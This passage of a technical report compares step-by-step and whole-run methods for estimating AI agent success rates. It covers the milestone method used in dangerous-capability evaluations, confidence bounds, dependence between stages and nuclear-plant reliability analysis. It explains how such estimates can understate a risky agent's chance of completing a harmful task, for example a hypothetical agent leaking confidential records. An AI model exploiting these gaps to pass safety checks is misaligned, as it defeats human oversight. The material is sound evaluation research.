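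Each of the effects described above could make the checks fail. If a model does worse after its own errors, the states have to include whether it has made any. If later steps are harder, as in Serval's ledger, the probabilities change with time. If the records mix easy and hard tasks, the runs still going after many steps come from a different mix of tasks than the runs that have just begun.

Tran-Truong and Le fitted Markov chains to half of the runs from seven simulated agent systems and used them to predict the success rate of the other half at each number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the method works on controlled data, but they have yet to test it on step-by-step records from benchmarks such as SWE-bench and τ-bench. It is therefore still unknown whether real agents behave enough like a Markov chain for the method to work.

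### Testing one task at several lengths

Testers need to observe the same task at several lengths to find out whether the hazard rate changes within it. Zhao proposes nested versions, in which each shorter task is the opening part of a longer one. Testers would run each version several times and insert errors into some of the runs.

Suppose an agent completes the first hour of a four-hour task 80% of the time. Its predicted success rate over longer portions of the task then differs considerably between hazard patterns.

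| Hazard rate within the task | One hour | Two hours | Four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 80% | 41% | 3% |

The comparison is within one task, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't produce the difference. A steeply rising hazard rate would be easy to tell from a constant one. Detecting a falling rate takes more data, because with 100 runs of each version, the 19-point difference at four hours is only about twice its standard error. Testers would need several such tasks, which would also show whether the pattern is the same in each.

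Testers could learn why the rate changes by inserting errors. In a random half of the runs, they would replace a correct intermediate result with a wrong one at a set point. They could then measure how often the agent notices the error and how often it repairs the damage, and check whether it makes more mistakes on later work that doesn't use the wrong result. Random assignment would rule out harder tasks as the explanation for any extra mistakes.

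In practice, tasks that divide cleanly are hard to find. An agent that knows it has to finish only the first hour's work may take shortcuts that would cause trouble later, so testers might have to give it the full task and score its work at each stage. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has begun to generate tasks of increasing length for web navigation, operating systems, databases and robots, and requires the lengths of the subtasks to add up to the length of the whole. The paper describes this work as a pilot. Tasks built this way could supply the nested versions, but testers would still need repeated runs and inserted errors to separate the possible causes.

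## Estimating outcomes too rare to see in whole runs

Counting whole runs reveals little about an outcome that almost never happens. If an agent completes a task once in 400 runs on average, a tester who runs it 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no success. The zero-failure bound then shows only that the success rate is probably below 3%, and 100 failures are also consistent with a rate of 1 in a million.

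Developers face this problem when they test whether an agent could do something dangerous. In these tests, completing the task is the harmful outcome, and even a small chance of it may be unacceptable. Breaking the task into steps seems unavoidable, because the agent may fail every whole run the developer has the resources to do and still succeed at parts of the task.

### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They used it on multi-step computer tasks that would cause concern if an agent could do them alone. The tester first runs the whole task several times. If the agent never succeeds, the tester divides the task into stages, each ending at a milestone, and starts the agent at each stage as if it had already reached the previous milestone. The agent attempts every stage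 several times, and the tester multiplies the success rates:

P(task succeeds) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where Mᵢ means that the agent reaches milestone i. This is the chain rule with one simplification, which is that each factor depends on the previous milestone but not on how the agent got there. The prepared starting state has to stand in for the agent's whole history. Even so, the method has an advantage over THERP, whose analysts have to judge how one step affects the next. Here the tester can measure it.

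Phuong and colleagues also calculated an upper credible bound, a value that the product of the stage success rates had a 97.5% probability of falling below. Before testing, they treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at each stage, then updated on the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one four-stage task in which two models failed all ten unaided attempts at every stage. The bound on the probability of success in one complete run was below 1 in 2,700.

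The starting assumption matters more as the number of stages grows. If every success rate is equally likely for each stage, the average is one-half per stage. Before any test, the expected success rate for the whole task is then 1 in 16 if it is divided into four stages and about 1 in a million if it is divided into twenty.

### Less random error for the same effort

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone method resembles subset simulation, which reliability engineers use to estimate very small failure probabilities. Both methods replace one rare event with a series of more likely ones. An earlier post by the same team, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, illustrates the benefit with a two-stage task. The agent has a 1 in 20 chance of success at each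 stage, so it completes the whole task once in 400 runs.

Of 100 whole runs, about 95 end at the first stage and provide no information about the second. Because each stage is only part of the task, the tester could run each one 100 times with roughly the same resources. In the team's simulation, the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times lower than that of the whole-run estimate, which reduces the typical error from 0.5 percentage points, twice the true success rate, to less than 0.2.

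The saving grows as the outcome gets rarer. With N whole runs, the variance divided by the square of the true success rate p is (1/p − 1)/N. With N attempts at each stage, it is approximately

[(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)]/N.

In the example, these come to 3.99 and about 0.4. Estimating p from whole runs needs many runs because 1/p is the product of all the 1/pᵢ, while the milestone formula adds them. Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions, and in the simulations eight stages did nearly as well as sixteen.

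### Milestone estimates against whole runs

An estimate with low variance can still be biased. To check for bias, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the team to count successes. The tasks involved programming, mathematics and logic, and had two to eight stages. For each task, the team made 100 whole runs and 100 attempts at every stage, using GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5. Each attempt at a later stage continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous stage.

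They scored the whole runs in two ways. Under strict scoring, the agent had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under outcome scoring, only the final answer counted. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper bound (97.5%) | Whole runs, strict scoring | Whole runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
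| Solve a gift-exchange puzzle | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of a refrigerant | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a sales file | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict scoring, the estimates fit well, and only one of the ten measured rates lay outside the interval. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the measured rate was above the upper bound. The gaps for four of those seven, the program, folder, refrigerant and sales tasks, are too large to be chance. Some of the others could be chance, since 100 runs leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

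The low estimates come from successful runs that don't follow the planned stages. In the folder task, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right final answer without getting every milestone right in order. The post gives several ways this can happen:

- The agent completes the stages in another order, for example installing a piece of software before signing up for a service instead of after.
- It gets past a stage without doing the earlier work. One question had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still guess correctly one time in 12.
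- It finds a method the tester didn't expect. In one problem, the model calculated in marathons per hour when the milestones assumed kilometres per hour.
- It reaches the milestone but doesn't show it, perhaps by forgetting to submit an intermediate answer.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, which should have favoured the method. They expect larger errors on open-ended work, such as fixing several bugs in a large program, which has no single right order. The method suits a task like downloading a program, creating an account in it and generating an address, because it is hard to see how an agent could do these things differently.

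The starting states can also cause errors in the estimate. In the program task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first stage, all with poor solutions, and the agent did badly when it continued from them. When the team replaced these with a solution written by a person, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The post treats the strict whole-run rate of 1% as the truth and concludes that the first estimate was too low and the second too high. But that rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with either estimate, so the experiment shows more clearly that the choice of starting state can change the estimate by a large factor.

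If the agent fails every attempt at a stage, Phuong and colleagues next turn to human help. At each step, the model proposes several actions and ranks them by preference, and an expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th proposal multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even accepting the model's first choice halves it. For the eight-step doubling task, the estimate can't exceed (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, although the agent succeeded in 96% of whole runs. Like the average HEP of a procedure's steps, this formula fails the test of splitting the work, because adding a trivial step halves the estimate but barely changes the task.

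The post proposes having the expert count how many of the proposals make progress. This gave 98% for the doubling task but 24% for the refrigerant task, where 91% of final answers were right. This version leaves out recovery because it assumes that an action that makes no progress never leads to success.

### What forty failures can support

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues returned to the four-stage record in October 2026 and asked what its forty failures show without any assumption about which success rates are likely beforehand. Their bound is the largest product of the four rates at which forty failures would still occur 2.5% of the time. The product is largest when the rates are equal, so

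(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 0.088 and a product of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. One complete run would therefore succeed less than about once in 16,600 times, with 97.5% confidence. Reaching the same bound with whole runs would take about 61,000 of them, all failures. The comparison leaves out the work of building the starting states.

Bounding each stage separately would give a much looser overall bound. Ten failures in ten attempts at one stage are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and multiplying four such rates gives about 0.9%. Treating the forty attempts as one record rules out that combination, because if all four rates were that high, the chance of forty failures would be about 4 in 10 million.

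An agent in use may try more than once, so the developer also needs to know the chance that it ever completes the task. That chance depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts at single stages, such a sequence can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last. Each of these B − 3 possibilities has a probability of at most 0.00006, so the chance of completing the task is at most 0.00006 × (B − 3), which is below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

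If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, its chance of getting four is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same forty failures support a 1% limit for only 10 attempts. In 185 attempts, such an agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

Extra testing helps far more in one case than in the other. The table shows how many attempts an agent can make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1%, calculated with the simpler formula for an agent that loses its progress.

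| Failures at each of four stages | Upper bound for one complete run | Attempts allowed if a failure erases all progress | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,200 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 16,600 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 240,000 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 1 in 3.7 million | 37,061 | 37 |

In many software tasks, an agent can keep at least some progress because files and accounts usually survive a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks with checkpoints, where a failure erases only the work since the last checkpoint. Those cases lie between the two columns.

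### Conditions for the saving

Forty short attempts can replace 61,000 whole runs only under strong conditions. The agent must have no other route to the goal and no way to skip a milestone, and both conditions failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. The prepared states must also represent those the agent reaches in use. More precisely, the agent's chance of passing a stage must never be higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. The test results can't confirm this because they include no attempts from states the agent reached on its own.

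A counterexample in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows that it isn't enough for the condition to hold on average. Suppose a hidden cause is present in a fraction r of deployments, and the agent passes every stage when it is present and none when it is absent. A tester who starts each attempt afresh will measure a success rate of r at both stages of a two-stage task and multiply them to get r². But the agent passes the first stage only if the hidden cause is present, in which case it also passes the second, so the true probability is r. If r is 1%, the tester will estimate 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100.

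The hidden cause might be a technique that the agent discovers in some runs and then keeps using. If the technique appears in the text of the run, continuing from the agent's own successful runs, as Højmark and colleagues did, would carry it into the next stage, but starting from a state written by a person would not. If the cause lies outside the text, such as a security flaw that exists on only some computers, neither method would reveal it unless the tester also reproduced those conditions.

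A shared cause can also explain a record of nothing but failures. An agent might fail at all four stages only because it formats its commands wrongly, and a small change to its instructions might fix all four. Forty failures from that one fault would be little evidence of what the agent could do after the fix. METR's guidelines on bringing out a model's full abilities (2024) recommend that evaluators first make a basic effort to do so, then examine the remaining failures and separate those that more work would probably fix.

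Dividing the task into more stages makes this problem worse. If the forty failures came from eight stages with five attempts each, the same calculation would lower the bound from 0.00006 to about 4 in a billion. The lower bound is justified if the agent has eight separate difficulties to overcome, but if one formatting fault caused every failure, the extra stages lower the bound without adding evidence, much as the finer analyses did in the Ispra benchmark.

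### Component tests without independence

Engineers who test safety software have studied how much remains of the saving if failures can depend on each other in any way. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, consider systems whose components have each passed a series of tests without failing. They don't assume that components fail independently, because different programs may share a flaw, for example one in the specification that their programmers worked from. Instead, they calculate the worst case consistent with the tests. Their upper bound on the system's failure probability is

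ln(1/α) / N,

where 1 − α is the confidence level. To find N, the analyst lists every smallest set of components whose joint failure would disable the system, adds up the tests for each set, and takes the lowest total.

If the system fails only when all its components fail, N is the total number of tests. With 3,000 tests, the 95% confidence bound is 0.001, the same as for 3,000 tests of the whole system. Testing the components separately therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, though it can still be practical when the parts aren't available at the same time. If any one of three components can disable the system, 1,000 tests of each give a bound of 0.003, which is worse than the bound from 3,000 tests of the whole system.

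An agent that has to pass every stage is like the system that fails only if every component fails, with passing a stage corresponding to a component failing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their saving disappears if the stages can depend on each other in any way. In that case, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives ln(40)/40, or about 9%, for the forty failures. This is roughly 1,500 times the bound of 0.00006, and the whole difference comes from the assumption about dependence.

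An evaluator may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the stages share no cause. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* addresses a similar situation in protection systems with two software channels, using the assessor's probability that the channels are no worse than independent. For the agent, if the evaluator is 99% sure that the lower bound applies and otherwise uses 9%, the average is roughly 0.1%, about sixteen times the lower bound. Finding out whether the stages share a cause would then help more than further attempts at each stage.

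### When an underestimate is unsafe

Most of these problems make the product too low. Other routes, shared causes, and differences in difficulty between attempts (heterogeneity) all make the agent more likely to finish than the product suggests.

When an agent is supposed to finish a task, underestimating its success rate is cautious. A company that relied on the milestone estimate for the folder task would expect 39% success and get 79%. It might miss a chance to use the agent, but it wouldn't depend on an agent that usually fails.

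The same underestimate is unsafe when completing the task is itself the harm. Suppose the program task had been dangerous and the developer had set a 1% limit on the agent's chance of completing it. The agent would have passed because the milestone method's upper bound was 0.3%, even though the agent reached the right result in three of 100 whole runs. Ignoring dependence between human failure events in a plant model is unsafe for the same reason.

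A tester who is worried about harm should therefore make choices that raise the estimate, such as accepting any route to the final outcome, assuming that the agent keeps its progress unless there is evidence that it can't, and starting each stage from the state that gives the agent the best chance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' bounds remain valid if the prepared states are more favourable than the real ones, because the measured rates only have to be at least as high as those in use. However, the post reports that starting from a solution written by a person raised the estimate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the tester may have to try several starting states.

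A bound that allows for any shared cause may be too loose to show that a harmless agent is safe. Lowering the 9% bound to 1 in 1,000 using Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would take about 3,700 failed attempts, as many as with whole runs.

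## Combining step models with whole-run measurements

When an outcome is too rare to count, a tester has to work out its probability from its stages. For most tasks, both step results and whole-run results are available, so a tester can use the step results to find where and why the task fails and the whole-run results to estimate the overall failure probability. HRA analysts have combined step-by-step and whole-task methods for decades, but mostly without the failure counts needed to estimate that overall probability.

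### Mixed methods in plant studies

THERP already combines a time curve for diagnosis with steps for execution, so an analyst who distrusts the curve can replace it and keep the steps. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, calculated how replacing the curve affects the estimated risk of the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland.

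They selected 25 actions that operators take after an accident has begun, such as starting recirculation. In the first model, they used THERP to estimate both the diagnosis and execution parts of each human error probability (HEP). In the second, they kept THERP for execution but estimated diagnosis with HCR/ORE (Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments), a method based on how long crews take to respond.

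HCR/ORE assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution with median T and spread σ. The probability that a crew has not started the right response by time t is then

P(no response by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The analyst adjusts the median for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of the controls and displays. A potential emergency, for example, lengthens it by 28%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew has 15 minutes, the median is 5 minutes and σ is 0.5. The crew then fails to respond in time with probability 1.4%. Lengthening the median by 28%, to 6.4 minutes, raises this to 4.4%. The analyst then adds the probability of failing to carry out the response.

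Replacing the diagnosis estimates lowered the plant's estimated core damage frequency by about a third, even though the sum of all 25 HEPs rose from 0.28 to 0.72. Twelve HEPs fell, 11 rose (one from 0.0045 to 0.053) and two stayed the same to two significant figures. The actions whose HEPs fell must therefore account for more of the plant's risk, but Kancev and Hausherr do not identify the actions, for reasons of confidentiality. Some of the percentage changes they print disagree with the HEPs beside them.

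The study shows that changing the holistic part of a mixed method can greatly change the plant's total even when every execution step stays the same. Without observed failures, it can't show which model is more accurate. HCR/ORE assumes that a crew will reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time, and it leaves out wrong actions, so it can't represent a crew that is confidently treating the wrong fault.

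### Starting broad and adding detail

Boring and Joe advise analysts to define human failure events (HFEs) from both the plant's equipment and the tasks people perform. The analyst first defines HFEs broadly, based on the equipment that people could disable, and screens out those that contribute little to risk. Task analysis of the rest may reveal errors that the first definitions missed, so the analyst revises the HFEs and screens them again. Subtasks can share one HFE if they are logically related and involve the same people and equipment, and if combining them doesn't hide a dependence that the plant model must include.

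This advice helps analysts decide which work to examine closely, but it doesn't cover how to calculate the finished event's HEP. The NRC's IDHEAS method, described in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017), covers both. It starts from an HFE that the plant modellers have already defined by its function. The analyst checks that the crew could complete the action with the available time, staff, cues and equipment, then draws the expected path through the procedures and marks the critical tasks (those whose failure would cause the HFE) and the opportunities to correct an error.

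For each critical task, the analyst chooses the ways the crew could fail, such as dismissing important data or misreading a procedure. Each failure mode has a decision tree about the conditions, and each path through the tree has an HEP that a panel of experts estimated in advance. The analyst judges the conditions but doesn't have to estimate the HEPs. Xing and colleagues expect this to reduce disagreement between analysts.

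IDHEAS treats time as a property of the whole action. The analyst compares the time the crew needs with the time available, allowing for uncertainty in both, to find the probability that time runs out. In IDHEAS-ECA, the later version, the NRC calls this contribution Pt and the contribution from the failure modes Pc. If the two are independent, the crew fails with probability

1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc).

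The 2017 version still used THERP's equations for dependence between human failure events. Under later NRC guidance, the analyst determines how the first failure changes the context of the next action, identifies the tasks and failure modes affected, and recalculates the human error probability. This seems better suited to cases like the Halden feedwater accident, where crews that had missed the first deadline then had more time and clearer signs of trouble.

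IDHEAS includes a check that the final human error probabilities are reasonable, and counts of whole-task failures would be most useful in that check. Analysts rarely have such counts, so the total probability still depends on the experts' estimates for the separate failure modes.

### An invented agent with twenty steps

Testers can count an agent's failures. In a hypothetical example, an office agent files each expense claim in 20 steps and makes an error on 1% of steps. The tester builds three step models, each more complete than the last, and then runs the agent on 300 different claims.

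| Estimate | Failure rate | Failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 1% error on each | 18.2% | 55 |
| The same, but the agent corrects 60% of errors | 7.7% | 23 |
| The same, and it also misreads 5% of requests at the start | 12.3% | 37 |
| Count of whole runs | 20% | 60 |

In the second model, only 0.4% of steps have an uncorrected error, so the failure rate is 1 − 0.996²⁰. In the third, the agent must also understand the request, which gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.996²⁰.

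The 95% confidence interval for the counted rate runs from about 16% to 25%. The fullest step model predicts 37 failures, about four standard errors below the 60 counted, so it is missing some. The crudest model's prediction falls inside the interval only because it includes errors that the agent later corrects, and these happen to offset the failures it leaves out.

That accident would matter if somebody changed the agent. If the developer removed the checks that let the agent correct errors, the crude model would still predict 18.2%, while the third model's prediction would rise from 12.3% to 22.3%. With only 30 runs and six failures, the interval would run from about 10% to 37%, so the tester couldn't tell that the third model was incomplete.

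The tester can read the 60 failed runs to look for the failures missing from the third model. Suppose that in 23 of them the company's portal rejected the agent's login when it tried to submit a correct claim. Adding a final stage that fails 8.8% of the time raises the model's predicted failure rate to 20%. A tester who didn't read the runs could reach the same total by raising the uncorrected error rate from 0.4% to 0.86% per step. The two revised models predict the same failure rate for the present task but different rates if conditions change.

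| Repair to the step model | Present task | After halving step errors | Task with 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login failure at the end | 20% | 16.7% | 26.2% |
| Raise the error rate of every step | 20% | 12.8% | 32.6% |

Real agents also fail in ways that no list of steps would include. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a search of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers had blamed a different agent for most of these failures.

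The same study suggests reading failed runs from the beginning. A language model annotated 95 of them and typically placed the original fault 18% of the way through, long before the visible symptom. In 37 of 88 runs with human labels, it chose an earlier step than the labellers, who were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run. That step is not necessarily where the original fault occurred.

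### Why accurate step figures don't fix the total

*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems, compares component tests with complete runs. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 planned each task correctly and whether the functions the model wrote passed their own tests. The table shows how many complete runs succeeded. The right-hand column is calculated from the published percentages.

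| | Plan right | Plan wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Functions pass their tests | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Functions fail their tests | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

A model that required both the plan and the functions to be right would allow at most seven successes in 57 tasks, but the agent succeeded on 17. In 12 of these, the plan or the functions had failed the component test. During a complete run, the agent saw error messages and poor results, and could use them to correct its work. It also failed two tasks for which both components were right.

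The component results are still useful for deciding what to improve. The agent succeeded on 45% of tasks when its plan was right and 14% when it was wrong, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. It succeeded on 46% when its functions were right and 25% when they were wrong, but with so few tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Better estimates for each step would not remove the need for whole runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, consider an agent with two steps that each succeed half the time, so a forecast of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated. If the same coin toss decides both steps, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If heads makes the first step succeed and tails the second, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the forecasts gives 25% in both cases. In general, for steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation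 ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The chain rule avoids this problem but still needs a label for each step. Lin and colleagues show that the choice of label matters. A tester could label a step successful if the task can still succeed afterwards, and failed otherwise. The run then succeeds exactly when every step does, even if the agent makes mistakes and recovers from them. But the tester can't observe that label during the run, because it depends on everything the agent might still do.

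*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last, the lowest or the average step confidence as the confidence for the whole run, instead of multiplying the step confidences together. A tester would still need the outcomes of complete runs to find out which of the three is most accurate.

### Choosing an estimate

Published advice only partly covers how to choose between step estimates and whole-run counts. The table combines that advice with several inferences, and its last column shows which is which.

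| Question | What follows from the answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision will the number serve? | Relying on an agent calls for a whole-run rate, and repairing it calls for step results | Boring and colleagues recommend task-level analysis for finding errors; the rest is inference |
| How many whole runs can the tester afford? | Ten failures give a rate with a typical error of about a third; with far fewer, the tester also needs steps | Sampling arithmetic; the threshold of ten is an inference |
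| Can the tester score the steps? | If not, step records can help to classify failures but can't supply error rates | Meyerson and colleagues could measure step errors because they knew every correct move |
| Are the prepared starting states realistic? | If not, multiplying the results of separate stages can give a figure that is too high or too low | Højmark and colleagues' experiments |
| Which direction of error is safe? | The tester should prefer assumptions that err in that direction | Inference, drawing on Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' bounds |

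The order in which to use these methods is also an inference. If the tester can do enough realistic whole runs, the failure rate of those runs is the estimate, and the steps are used to explain it. If the outcome is too rare for that, the tester multiplies stage results, provided the stages can be scored and the starting states are realistic. If those conditions don't hold, the developer should restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on a calculated probability.

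For the expense agent, 60 failures are enough to estimate the failure rate directly from the count. Underestimating failures is the unsafe error here, so a company that files 400 claims a month should plan for about 100 failures, the upper end of the interval, rather than the expected 80.

Step tests are better than whole runs for checking a repair. Eliminating the initial misreading would lower the whole-run failure rate only from 20% to 15.8%, a difference that would be hard to detect reliably with another 300 whole runs. Testing the first step alone on 300 requests would show the improvement clearly, because the old version would misread about 15 of them and the repaired version would misread none.

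Now suppose the agent might send confidential records to an outside address, and the company will accept this in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. After 300 runs without a case, the tester knows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is probably within the company's limit would take about 30,000 runs without a case. The tester therefore has to test the stages separately and, because an underestimate is unsafe, choose the options that give a higher estimate.

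Whole runs can still check the early stages. If the stage tests predict that the agent will find and open the records in 2% of runs, 1,000 whole runs should include about 20 cases. Sixty cases would suggest that there is another route to the records or a cause shared between stages, and the estimate for the whole sequence would probably also be too low. Twenty cases would give only limited reassurance, because the final stage would remain untested. This check is an inference from Højmark and colleagues' comparison, which covered complete tasks that agents could already do.

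### New models and longer tasks

Past runs may be a poor guide to a new model or a different kind of task, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* provides some evidence for this. Its method summarises the steps of each run in 48 features, such as how the model's confidence in its own words changes between steps. It then fits a logistic regression to whether past runs succeeded, so the whole-run results determine how much weight each feature gets.

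The researchers fitted the regression on one benchmark and used it on others. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates) and the ranking score that Kaddour and colleagues used, where 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell compares a regression fitted on the benchmark itself with one fitted on a different benchmark.

| Fitted on | Used on | Calibration error: own, brought in | Ranking score: own, brought in |
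|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.08, 0.07 | 73%, 73% |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.10, 0.30 | 71%, 63% |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.06, 0.03 | 67%, 69% |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.03, 0.50 | 64%, 65% |

The objection holds for the overall level of the forecasts. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, they were off by 50 percentage points on average. But they ranked the runs as well as before, so the step signals were still useful and the error was mainly in the overall level. A tester could correct this with a modest number of new runs. On GPQA the ranking also got worse, and correcting the level wouldn't fix that.

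Analysts should therefore repeat the whole-run count whenever the model or the kind of task changes, and keep the step model only as far as the new results support it. Twenty failures in 100 runs would put the failure rate at 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Fitting on more varied past runs may also help. A regression fitted on seven benchmarks had a calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, slightly better than the 0.14 from one fitted on GAIA itself.

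This reply is weaker for tasks that are too long to run. For the expense agent, about 200 runs of a 40-step task would usually show which of the two repairs was closer. If those runs aren't possible, the tester has to assume that step error rates stay the same as tasks grow. Meyerson and colleagues found these rates very stable as they added disks to their puzzle, but in Serval's ledger one kind of error became several times more common in the second half. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all stages of runs of up to 50 steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. A cautious forecast for the untested 40-step task would therefore give both results, 26% and 33%, and the assumption behind each.
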